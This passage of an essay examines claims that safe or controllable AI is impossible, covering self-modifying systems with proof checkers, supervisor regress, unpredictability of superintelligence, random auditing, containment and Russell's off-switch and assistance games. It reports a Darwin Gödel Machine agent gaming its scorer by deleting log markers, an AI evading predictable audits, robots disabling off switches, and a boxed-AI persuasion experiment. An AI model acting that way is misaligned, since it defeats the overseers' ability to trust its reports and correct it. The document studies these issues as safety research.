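Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that a safety certificate can last only if the system has stopped changing what it computes. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) counts against this by describing a working interpreter, a program that runs other programs, that can change its own rules while running. Anyone, including a language model, may propose a change, but the interpreter adopts it only with a Lean proof that everything that worked before still gives the same result. One accepted change lets a number act as multiplication, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The interpreter now computes something new, and the guarantee still holds. The checker rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no valid proof for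 it exists. The system is small, and preserving old results is much easier to specify than avoiding harm, but a small counterexample is enough because the claim covers all self-modifying systems.

Amin's approach can avoid the Löbian obstacle, which arises when T has to prove that a successor that acts on T's proofs will get good results. In the forum thread *Here’s a concrete way you could try to get stable self-modification*, one participant suggests requiring a proof of safety with every modification, and another replies that this is where MIRI's research started. Designers can instead require only that each new version keeps the checker and sends every action through it, which T can prove from the program's text. People who believe T's theorems can then conclude that the actions are safe, which T itself could not prove.

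The system could also replace its checker with a faster one after proving that the new one accepts nothing the old one would reject. It couldn't justify replacing T with a stronger formal system in the same way, because T can't prove that the stronger system is reliable. People would have to decide whether to make that change.

### Who supervises the supervisor?

Gumbau Mezquita's other argument is a dilemma about using one AI to supervise another. If the supervisor is weaker than the AI it audits, it sees only part of what the AI does, and the AI can misbehave in the rest. If the supervisor is strong enough to represent everything the AI does, it must itself be a general AI and needs its own supervisor. Adding more supervisors still leaves the last one unsupervised. The argument's targets include debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a weaker judge.

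The argument about weak supervisors holds only for supervisors that just watch behaviour. Gumbau Mezquita defines a weak supervisor as one that sees the AI's responses to a limited set of inputs, and a program can behave well on all of those inputs and badly on the next. But a supervisor can also read the program, or a proof about it. The proof about the greenhouse wrapper is a few sentences long and covers every input.

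The theorem assumes that every strong supervisor modifies itself because, Gumbau Mezquita argues, a supervisor has to be able to represent any computation the AI might carry out. Even if that were so, it wouldn't mean that the supervisor has to rewrite its own program. A proof checker can be small, fixed and far less capable than whatever wrote the proof. Lean's checker, for example, could confirm a proof of the Riemann hypothesis but could not find one.

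A proof checker ends the regress after one step, but people still have to accept the checker, the computer it runs on, the axioms of T and the specification without a further proof of the same kind. People can read a small checker and run several independent ones. Extra checkers don't help if the specification is bad, as Karazoupis's test showed.

The greater difficulty is finding the proofs. Today's tools can verify only transformers far smaller than a large language model, so a checker that required a proof of good behaviour would reject every new version of a large language model. Each new version would also have to stay out of use until the checker finished, and a company in a hurry might not want to wait. Gumbau Mezquita points out that if a new version starts work before then, nobody knows in the meantime whether it is safe.

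### From proofs to tests

The Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in the 2000s, is the best-known design for a system that rewrites itself only after a proof. It starts with an ordinary program for acting in the world and a second program that searches for proofs. The machine may replace any part of itself, including the proof searcher, as soon as it proves that making the change now is worth more, by a stated measure of success, than continuing to run its current code.

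Fallenstein and Soares argue that the Löbian obstacle also applies to Gödel machines. A Gödel machine can't prove that a successor using the same axioms is reliable. It also can't prove that a change would do strictly better than leaving itself alone, because it can't rule out that its axioms are inconsistent. Inconsistent axioms prove everything, so the unchanged machine might accept any plan, and by luck this could be the best one. Some rewrites may have proofs that don't rely on general trust in the axioms, so the argument doesn't exclude them all, but it does affect the large redesigns that made Gödel machines attractive.

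In 2025 Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine, which replaces the proof with tests. They argued that in practice nobody can prove a net benefit for most modifications. Their system is a coding agent, made up of a language model and the tools and instructions it uses to edit software. The agent examines its own failures, proposes an improvement and rewrites its own code, but the language model stays fixed. The new version then attempts a set of programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins an archive of versions, any of which may become the parent of the next.

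After 80 rounds, the best version of the agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults, up from 20.0% for the original. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. No Gödel machine has produced comparable results. The agent's improvements included better editing tools and a step that generates several solutions and chooses among them.

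The Darwin Gödel Machine gave up any guarantee about cases outside the tests. A score of 50% on programming tasks is good evidence of skill at similar tasks, but no evidence that a version won't delete somebody's files. To guard against such harm, the researchers ran the agents in isolation with time limits, among other precautions. Errors can also build up over successive versions. If each of 80 successive changes had an independent 1% chance of introducing a fault that the tests miss, the chance of at least one such fault would be about 55%. With proofs, the eightieth version is as well supported as the first, as long as the proof checker and the specification are right.

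Tests are also less reliable when the system can alter them. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop its agents from falsely claiming to have used tools, for example to have run tests. The scoring program looked for markers in the agents' logs. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The researchers noticed because they had kept a record of every change. Preventing the agents from editing the scoring program and the logs would have prevented this particular trick without a proof about the agents themselves.

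## Can people oversee a system whose decisions they cannot predict?

The theorems of computability apply to programs of any intelligence, but in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), Yampolskiy makes an argument specific to systems smarter than every human. He argues that nobody can foresee everything such a system will decide, and so nobody can make it completely safe.

### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy calls an intelligent system unpredictable if people who know its final goals still can't foresee, exactly and every time, which actions it will choose to reach them. The proof is by contradiction:

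1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then that person can make the same decisions.
3. So that person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The proof has to suppose that people can predict every decision, because predicting all but one of a million decisions would not contradict the definition. It therefore shows only that people will fail to predict at least one decision. That might be the decision that matters most, but the proof gives no reason to expect that.

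Step 2 also requires the prediction to arrive in time. A reader of *Vinge's Principle*, a page on Arbital, a reference site about AI and mathematics, points out that anyone could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its program on paper. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second. A person checking one position a second, without sleep, would need over 1,100 years to repeat three minutes of its computation, so the prediction would be correct but too late to use in a game.

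Running a copy of the program is much faster. If an overseer runs an exact copy on the same inputs while the original waits, the overseer learns what the original will decide without becoming any smarter, so step 3 fails. Similarly, in an old trick, a novice plays two grandmasters at once and passes each one's moves to the other, making grandmaster moves in both games without being a grandmaster. But a copy needs the same inputs as the original. Once the original acts on the world, its next input depends on how the world responds, which the overseer may not know in advance.

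People can also predict decisions after hearing them explained. A patient who could never have planned her own heart surgery can follow the surgeon's explanation and then predict the surgeon's next step. This works only if the explanation is true, but checking a plan can be much easier than devising one.

The remaining claim is that nobody can predict every decision of a superintelligence unaided and in time. Arbital's version of the principle has similar conditions. It excludes "machine aid" and applies only where perfect play is out of reach. It doesn't apply to tic-tac-toe, for example, because adults already know the best moves and a superintelligence can't find better ones. With those conditions, the claim is hard to dispute.

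Safety depends on what a system never does, and we can often know that without knowing what it will do. Yampolskiy's conclusion that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility" therefore doesn't follow. Nobody could say which of its four actions the greenhouse wrapper would emit next, but a proof of a few sentences showed that it would never emit a fifth. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) gives the example of a novice playing a strong chess program. The novice can't imagine everything the program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over.

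Yampolskiy says his result doesn't rule out "better-than-random statistical analysis", but means that such analysis can never be perfect. He adds that developers can still aim for safer AI because they can make some predictions about the systems they design.

### Harder moves, easier outcomes

The idea behind the proof is older. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. According to *Vingean uncertainty*, a page on LessWrong, the editor John Campbell rejected it with the reply "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that an author can't work out what a much more intelligent character would do. Yudkowsky later added that we can still know a good deal about such a character, and that in one respect we know more as its intelligence grows.

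Chess shows how. If you always knew where Deep Blue would move, you could play as well as Deep Blue by moving there yourself. Its programmers played far worse than Deep Blue, so they couldn't have known. But they could predict that it would usually win. Chess organisations express this kind of prediction with the Elo rating system, in which a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of

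E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Equal players expect 0.5. At a gap of 400 points the stronger player expects 0.91, and at 800 points 0.99. As the gap widens, the weaker player has less idea how the game will go and more certainty about how it will end.

A system's decisions don't become harder to predict without limit as it gets more intelligent. Yampolskiy suggests as a rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence between the system and the person predicting it. But in *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky says he plays chess too badly to tell Kasparov from an ordinary grandmaster. He would guess the same move for either, and only his forecast of who wins would differ.

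*Vingean uncertainty* describes an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue. Suppose you assign a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible moves in every position. RandomBlue picks its moves at random with those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both players, yet you expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A move you thought unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, you have probably missed something. Your forecast of the result must therefore come from knowing that Deep Blue chooses its moves in order to win, rather than from your forecasts of the moves.

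People who can't predict a system's decisions can still be confident of the outcome, but only if they know what the system is trying to achieve. Yudkowsky describes a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict a single turn, but he is confident of arriving because his friend knows the way and wants him to catch his flight. If the friend secretly wanted to go somewhere else, knowing the city well would make the friend more likely to take him there instead.

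Suppose you are 90% sure that a chess program is trying to win, and think there is a 10% chance that it is trying to lose, which any player can do by resigning. With an 800-point rating advantage, its expected score is 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.89. Making the program stronger can never raise this above 0.9, because of the 10% chance that it is trying to lose. For a program this strong, nearly all the remaining doubt about the result is about its goal.

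Several writers answer that people will know the system's goal because they will choose it. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, who call this humanity's "one key advantage" over a more intelligent system. Nick Bostrom also argued that we could forecast a world run by superintelligences by working out which values their creators would give them. This argument fits Deep Blue, whose programmers wrote down what counted as winning, better than it fits a trained network. Developers choose the score that training improves, but the network may learn to pursue something that only correlated with a high score in training.

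People can predict some things about a system without knowing its final goal. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy and computing power, so a capable system might well seek both, and an overseer can treat attempts to get them as a warning sign. The physicist Michael Nielsen proposed using the laws of physics to rule out some futures, since no system can break them whatever its goal. This gives the overseer a very loose limit on what the system could do. Neither prediction helps much in deciding whether to trust the system to run a hospital.

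### Computational irreducibility

Some processes are hard to predict even though they involve no intelligence. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if predicting its behaviour takes almost as many steps as the process itself. A coin that turns over every minute is reducible, because anyone can tell which side will be up after a million minutes by checking whether a million is even.

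Wolfram (2023) argues in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* that nobody can guarantee an AI will "never do anything bad" if its behaviour or that of its environment is computationally irreducible. He adds that the only systematic way to avoid surprises is to make the system reducible, which prevents it from using the full power of computation.

A superintelligence would have no shortcut through an irreducible process either, so irreducibility doesn't give the more intelligent side an advantage. An overseer with a computer ten times as fast can still predict the result by running a copy of the process and seeing how it ends first. This takes a lot of computing power, but the amount depends on how much the system computes, not on how intelligent it is.

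An irreducible process can still have features that are easy to predict. Israeli and Goldenfeld's *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* studies this with cellular automata. These are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, in which every cell updates at each step according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are eight possible trios of values, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. Rule 110 assigns 0 to the trios 111, 100 and 000, and 1 to the other five.

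```
old trio:         111  110  101  100  011  010  001  000
new middle cell:   0    1    1    0    1    1    1    0
```

This rule can carry out any computation if the starting row encodes the right program, so it is irreducible. But Israeli and Goldenfeld point out that the pattern 01010 can appear only in the starting row. The proof has three cases, because the pattern's middle cell is 0, and the rule produces a 0 only when that cell and its two neighbors were 000, 111 or 100 in the previous row.

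- If it was 000, the cell to the left of the middle had an old trio ending in 00, which gives 0. The pattern needs 1.
- If it was 111, that same cell had an old trio ending in 11, and it became 1, so the trio was 011. The first cell of the pattern then had an old trio ending in 01, which gives 1. The pattern needs 0.
- If it was 100, the cell to the right of the middle had an old trio beginning with 00, and it became 1, so the trio was 001. The last cell of the pattern then had an old trio beginning with 01, which gives 1. The pattern needs 0.

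So a system that can run any program also has a property of the form "never does X", which anyone can check by hand. This property doesn't limit what the system can compute.

Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for such simplicity systematically. They grouped cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single value, and searched for a rule that correctly predicts these values without using the detail inside the blocks. Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. But if we divide its row into blocks of three cells and call a block black only when all three cells are 1, the blocks follow a simple rule that shrinks black regions steadily from both ends. A black region ten blocks wide vanishes after fifteen steps of the original rule, regardless of the smaller patterns around it. The search succeeded for 240 of the 256 rules. Israeli and Goldenfeld don't know whether it failed for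 the other 16 because they lacked computing power or for a deeper reason. Their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, argues that almost all cellular automata become predictable in this sense at a large enough scale.

However, they chose whichever blocks made prediction possible, and an overseer can't choose what to care about in that way. Knowing that 01010 is absent helps an overseer only if 01010 does harm. Wolfram accepts that every irreducible system has "pockets of computational reducibility", but it is still disputed whether the properties that matter for safety lie in one of them. Designers can sometimes ensure that they do, as the greenhouse wrapper does for its list of actions. This is harder to ensure for the effects of those actions on plants, weather and people, which nobody designed.

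### Forecasts that defeat themselves

A system that learns how people expect it to act could do something else. If an overseer has to announce whether a robot will turn left or right, and the robot is programmed to read the announcement and turn the other way, no announcement can be correct. This is the diagonal argument again, and the robot needs no intelligence, since a toy with a light sensor could do the same.

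The overseer in this example may understand the robot perfectly. After announcing "left", the overseer can write "right" in a sealed envelope and be correct. The overseer cannot make a true forecast that the robot reads, but can avoid this problem by keeping the forecast secret, unless the robot can work it out for itself.

A forecaster that uses probabilities can be right even about a machine that does the opposite of what it predicts. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) describes an idealised forecaster that answers questions about machines which can consult the same forecaster. Suppose a machine asks whether it is more likely than not to turn left, then does the opposite of the answer. If the forecaster answers yes or no with equal probability, the machine turns left half the time. A forecast of 50% is then exactly right, but it doesn't tell an overseer which way the machine will turn.

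Oversight is at risk when it depends on forecasting a specific action, and the system can learn or infer the forecast before acting and has a reason to act differently. For example, an AI might keep a company's accounts while auditors check only the ones they expect it to tamper with. If the AI can read their list, it can tamper with the others. Auditors can avoid this problem by checking every change before it takes effect or by choosing accounts at random, because neither method relies on a forecast that the AI could learn.

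If people randomly check 10% of changes, an AI that makes 50 improper changes has only about a 0.5% chance of avoiding every check. But if a single change is enough to ruin the company, the AI has a 90% chance of avoiding a check on it. Random checks therefore work well against repeated small offences but poorly against one large one. Limits that don't depend on predicting the AI's decisions work against both. If the wrapper's AI were given a prediction that it would open the vent, it could close the vent instead, but it still couldn't send a fifth command.

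### Must a controller match what it controls?

Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, produced two results that seem to limit what weak overseers can do. One is the law of requisite variety, which the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published in the 1950s. It applies when a regulator sees which disturbance has occurred and picks a response, and the disturbance and response together determine the outcome. If different disturbances always lead to different outcomes under any one response, then the number of different outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. So if an AI can take 1,000 actions and its overseers have only four responses, they can't reduce the number of possible outcomes below 250.

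The law is correct, but its second condition excludes the most useful kind of response, one that leads to the same outcome whatever the AI was about to do. A working off switch does this, and so does a filter that replaces every forbidden action with "do nothing". One such response is enough to reduce 1,000 possible outcomes to one. The law also counts outcomes without separating the bad from the acceptable. If all 250 are acceptable, the overseers have nothing to fix. They need as much variety as the AI only if they want one exact outcome and have no single response that produces it whatever the AI does.

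Ashby and Roger Conant's good regulator theorem, proved in 1970, shows that the simplest optimal regulator of a system always gives the same response when the system is in the same state. A regulator is optimal here if it makes the outcome as uniform as possible, as measured by entropy, and the theorem assumes that its response can depend on the full state of the system. A regulator that gave different responses in the same state, with different outcomes, could make the outcome more uniform by sticking to one of them. This result is much weaker than the theorem's slogan, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, which suggests that people would need a model of a superintelligence to control it.

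To count as a "model" here, a regulator only has to respond to each state of the system in a fixed way. A thermostat that turns the heating on below 20 degrees and off above it is therefore a model of the room, even though it contains no information about walls, windows or weather. A regulator that gives the same response in every state also qualifies. The theorem defines the best regulator as the one that makes outcomes most uniform, whether or not they are good, so a regulator that produced the same disastrous outcome every time would be optimal.

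In a comment on *Belief in Intelligence*, a reader uses a thermostat to explain how we can know an outcome without knowing the actions that lead to it. Nobody can say when the heating will come on next Tuesday, but the room will be at 20 degrees. The thermostat measures the temperature and corrects it without predicting anything, which works because a slightly cold room does no harm while it warms up. People can oversee an unpredictable system in the same way if its mistakes show up early and can be undone. If the first mistake could be irreversible, overseers need a limit already in place to prevent it.

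*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, raises the related worry that a helper more capable than the person it helps must in some sense be "bigger", which seems to make that person a poor supervisor. This is a real problem if the supervisor has to judge each action on its merits, but less of one if they only have to notice a bad result, such as a cold house, and can still reach the switch.

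### Is control impossible by definition?

Some writers go further and rule out control without examining any particular method. In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider defines complete control as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements, and argues that it is unattainable. Because this definition requires full predictability, Yampolskiy's proof already rules out complete control of a superintelligence by an unaided person. But control in the ordinary sense doesn't require full predictability, since a passenger who can stop a car has control of it without predicting its every turn.

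Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, claims that no possible world contains a superintelligence under human control. The argument resembles Yampolskiy's, with "limit" in place of "predict". Rudnick argues that anyone who limits what a superintelligence can do must be at least as intelligent as it is, and since no human is, no human can limit one.

Rudnick recognises that the first premise is false of intelligence in general. A parasitic fungus, though less intelligent than an ant, takes over the ant's muscles and makes it climb and bite into a leaf, where the fungus grows out of its body. He replies that the premise concerns only superintelligences, and that intelligence may have a threshold above which nothing less intelligent can impose limits. In support, he cites an experiment in which Yudkowsky played an AI confined to a text terminal and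 twice persuaded a human gatekeeper to let it out. If a human can do this, a superintelligence probably can too.

That is evidence that people make bad gatekeepers, but Rudnick has to show that limiting a superintelligence is logically impossible, and a single conceivable exception would refute that. A superintelligence could run on a computer with a timer that cuts the power after an hour. It might escape before then, but unless it must escape in every possible world, there is one in which a person has used a timer to limit a superintelligence.

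Rudnick also compares control to a fair game of chess, which a person can't win against a program such as AlphaZero. But designers set up the board, so they don't have to make the game fair. If AlphaZero starts with only a king, it can't beat anybody, because a lone king can't deliver checkmate. Physical limits can restrict an AI in a similar way. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* proposes safety bounds that hardware enforces whatever the software does.

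But the comparison with chess has a weakness that favours Rudnick. We know all the rules of chess, but not all the ways a machine could affect the world. Yudkowsky calls this danger "strong cognitive uncontainability". It arises when an agent knows facts we don't and can use them in ways we wouldn't recognise in advance as likely to succeed. People in the tenth century couldn't have built a prison secure against twentieth-century technology, because they didn't know about explosives or radio. This is a good reason to doubt any particular method of containing an AI, but it comes from experience, not from the definition of superintelligence.

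Rudnick considers two further objections. One is that people might give an AI a goal before it becomes superintelligent, and it might keep that goal as it improves. The other is that a superintelligence might consent to a limit. He answers that such control is "insignificant", because a significant limit has to last as long as the AI does, and these limits last only as long as the AI chooses to keep them. He has a point about consent, since people who depend on a system's consent don't control it themselves. But he also argues that a cosmic ray could flip a bit and change the AI's goal. By that standard nobody controls a car either, however intelligent the driver, because its brakes could fail before it is scrapped.

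A more moderate claim is that control gets harder as intelligence grows. The essay *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* starts from the idea that more intelligent agents have better models of their environment. It argues that to predict such an agent we would have to capture its model, and that we can't do this with a worse one. This last step is too quick, because a prediction needs only the parts of the agent's model that affect the answer. A dog has a much worse model of the world than its owner, but it can predict quite well when the owner will fill its bowl. The essay also accepts that good approximations may be possible.

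Its other argument is better. The goal a system learns will probably differ a little from the one people intended. A weak system with a slightly wrong goal does slightly wrong things, but a strong one may satisfy that goal in extreme ways that badly harm whatever the goal left out. So the more capable a system is, the more accurately people need to know its goal before they let it act. This agrees with the chess calculation, in which doubt about the goal came to account for almost all the remaining uncertainty.

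The best reply is that people can reduce how accurately they need to predict the system's decisions. They can give it fewer ways to act, keep its actions reversible, or design it to accept correction when its goal turns out to be wrong. Each of these measures makes the system less useful, and each has to keep working as the system improves. According to the essay, nobody knows whether safety work, with help from AI itself, will progress faster than the problem gets harder.

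## What is Russell's case for provably beneficial AI?

Russell argues that whether a machine accepts correction depends on how its designers define its objective. A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to resist being stopped, while one that has to serve people's preferences without knowing exactly what they are has a reason to let people stop it. Russell and his colleagues have proved that, in a simple mathematical model, a machine of the second kind never gains by disabling its off switch.

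### The trouble with fixed objectives

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls the usual approach to AI the "standard model". People state an objective, and the machine looks for the actions most likely to achieve it. This works for chess, where the rules define winning, but works badly in ordinary life, because people rarely manage to write down everything they care about. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a vacuum-cleaning robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt. Its best strategy is to repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again.

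In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell describes how social media companies use software that selects posts to get as many clicks as possible. The software can do this by finding posts people like, but also by changing people so that their clicks are easier to predict. Russell thinks this may be contributing to political extremism.

Anyone can switch off a vacuum cleaner that is spilling dirt, but a more capable machine might prevent this. If a robot's only objective is to fetch coffee, being switched off would make it fail, so disabling the switch helps it succeed, even if it has no instinct for survival. As Russell writes in *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI*, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The same reasoning, which Stephen Omohundro set out in 2008, applies to almost any fixed objective, including a wrong one that people urgently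 want to change.

### Three principles

In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell proposes three principles for a different kind of machine:

1. Its only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, it is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its information about them comes ultimately from human behaviour.

"Preferences" here means everything people care about in how the future goes. "Behaviour" includes commands, requests, choices, permission and even doing nothing. A robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning learns that the owner wants coffee, but does not start to want coffee for itself.

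Russell writes in his slides that the robot "isn't given an objective". More precisely, it has an objective but doesn't fully know what that objective requires.

Researchers have long built machines that are uncertain about the state of the world, but they have mostly ignored uncertainty about the objective. Russell suggests this is because a machine that will never learn more about its objective can replace the possibilities with their average and behave just as well. For example, a robot gardener might think its owner equally likely to value a new rose bed at +10 or at −4. If it can't find out which, it should treat the bed as worth +3 and plant it, but if it can ask, it should ask first. Averaging is therefore a mistake whenever people can still tell the machine more about what they want.

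### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned these ideas into a two-player game, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and which researchers now usually call an assistance game. It has the following parts:

- a set of world states S, with a human H and a robot R who each have a set of possible actions;
- a rule T that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions;
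- a set Θ of possible preferences, one of which, θ, is the human's;
- a payoff R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, both actions and the human's preferences;
- a probability distribution P₀ over the starting state and θ;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which reduces the weight of later payoffs.

The human knows θ and the robot does not, though both know P₀. At every step, both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. Both then receive the same payoff, and both aim to maximise the expected value of

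R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …,

where Rₜ is the payoff at step t.

The robot learns about θ by Bayes' rule. If b(θ) is the probability it gives to θ before seeing the human's action, its new probability is proportional to

b(θ) × P(a_H | s, θ),

where the last term is the probability that a human with preferences θ would take that action in state s. The robot therefore needs a model of how people act on their preferences.

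Because the human and the robot share the same payoff, the human has a reason to teach the robot. In an example from the same paper, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The human makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49. A human working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. A robot that expects this can infer only that θ is below 0.5 when it sees two staples. Its average estimate will be 0.25, so it will make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human gives up 0.02 by making one of each, the robot will take θ to be 0.5 and make 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

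An older method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers people's objectives from their behaviour, assuming they act as if they were alone. That assumption fails here because the human does better by choosing actions that help the robot learn their objectives.

### The off switch

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, apply this approach to a single decision. The robot has thought of an action whose value to the human, U, it doesn't know. It can do one of three things:

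- act at once, bypassing the off switch, which yields U;
- switch itself off, which yields 0;
- propose the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the human is rational and knows U. The human will allow the action if U is positive and press the switch if U is negative. Waiting therefore yields U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, which is max(U, 0). Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must hold on average, so

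E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0),

where E is the expected value according to the robot's beliefs. The left side is the value of deferring to the human, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two options. Deferring is never worse. It is strictly better if the robot thinks that U might be positive and might be negative.

For example, suppose a household robot is considering throwing out a box of old papers. It estimates a 90% chance that this is worth +10 to the owner, who would like the space, and a 10% chance that it is worth −20, because the box contains treasured letters. Throwing the box out at once has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. Switching itself off is worth 0. Deferring to the owner is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, since the owner will switch the robot off if the letters are there. The robot therefore gains 2 by letting the owner control the off switch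 instead of acting at once.

This gain depends on the robot's uncertainty:

| Chance that the action is harmful | Act at once | Switch off | Defer | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 9.97 | 0 | 9.99 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 7 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| 50% | −5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 100% | −20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Russell insists that the robot be uncertain whether its action is good, because a robot that is certain gains nothing by waiting for the human. If it also expects the human to sometimes press the off switch by mistake, it does better to ignore the switch.

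The human's choice also has to carry information. If lightning rather than the owner decided whether the robot stayed on, waiting would be worth 7 times the chance of staying on, which is never more than 7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to the standard decision-theory theorem that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly proves that a robot that estimates U from a signal the human sends never disables the switch if the human is fully rational.

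Designers who make the robot more uncertain to keep it safe can go too far, because a robot with no idea what people want won't know which action to propose. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer but reduced its usefulness, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

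### What "provably" covers

The off-switch theorem is a guarantee about an idealised game. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell claims only that "at least in simple cases" there is a template for machines that are beneficial under "reasonable (if not strictly true) assumptions". According to Cheng's *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Russell told an Oxford audience in February 2025 that such results might someday underpin provably beneficial AI.

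Several assumptions concern the human, who must know enough about whether the action is good to choose correctly, and must never press the switch by mistake. Others concern the robot, which must really be maximising the human's payoff and must describe its proposal accurately. The switch must also work, and using it must have no downside.

The theorem also assumes that the robot's prior, meaning the probabilities it starts with, gives some probability to harm. If the robot has ruled out the treasured letters, it expects 10 whether it waits or not, and may throw the box out. The prior doesn't otherwise have to be accurate. If the robot defers to a rational human, the human gets max(U, 0) and so is never worse off than without the robot, even if the robot badly misjudged the odds.

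Russell lists other results about assistance games, each with its own conditions. Under one, a robot that solves such a game has non-negative value to people, given assumptions about the bias of its prior and about the prior's support (the possibilities to which it gives nonzero probability).

The robot will also generally avoid changing features of the world if it doesn't know their value to people. Russell cites work by Rohin Shah and colleagues on what can be learned about people's preferences from the state of the world. People have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves to some extent, so an unbroken vase in a busy hallway suggests that somebody has been careful with it. The inference depends on that assumption, which doesn't always hold, since people also live with plenty of things they would happily change.

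A robot that knows nothing about people's preferences can still help by giving them more options, which Russell calls "empowering" them. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models that help people write text such as code. The method trains the assistant to write only the stretches of text that another model predicts with high confidence, and leaves the important design decisions to the user. It doesn't try to infer the user's goal.

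Russell also uses assistance games to answer a worry about reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns to collect as much numerical reward as it can. If a person enters the reward, the machine might do best by forcing that person to enter a high number. In an assistance game, the number is only evidence of what the person wants, so the machine loses information and gains nothing by interfering with it. The machine also can't gain by making the person's preferences easier to satisfy, provided its objective refers to the original ones.

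### Why people don't have to predict the machine

The off-switch theorem doesn't require people to foresee the machine's decisions, so Yampolskiy's argument from unpredictability doesn't affect it. The inequality holds for every possible value of U, even if the robot proposes something no person would have thought of. The human only has to judge the proposal after hearing it, though that may be very hard.

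As in the chess examples, people still need to know what the machine is trying to achieve. Russell's approach tries to settle this by designing the machine to satisfy human preferences. If that really is its objective, greater ability should make the outcome better.

The theorems of Turing and Rice don't apply either, because Russell doesn't propose to inspect arbitrary programs. He starts with a game whose solutions are good for people and wants engineers to build machines that solve it. As with the greenhouse wrapper, the proof covers whatever the clever part of the machine produces. But it assumes that the machine solves the game, and engineers would have to show separately that each neural network does.

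### From ten goals to 10^400

Solving an assistance game exactly takes a great deal of computation. "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2016) made this easier by showing that the robot needs to remember only the current state and its beliefs about θ, not the whole history of the game. This turns the two-player game into a problem for a single decision-maker with incomplete information, but such problems are still very hard to solve.

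*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced a much faster method and tried it on a cooking game in which only the human knows the recipe. In some situations, the human's best move was to wait, because adding an ingredient was more likely to mislead the robot. Someone cooking alone would waste time by waiting. Games of this period typically had around ten possible goals or fewer.

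*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies an assistance game with over 10^400 possible goals. In a version of the video game Minecraft, a human player sees the plan of a house, and an assistant has to help build it without seeing the plan. The building site has 11 × 10 × 10 positions, and each can hold one of ten types of block, including air. Both players gain a point for each correct change and lose one for each incorrect change, whoever makes it.

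A standard reinforcement-learning method failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The researchers got slightly better results by rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, but they warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might then keep the human from building so it could place the blocks itself.

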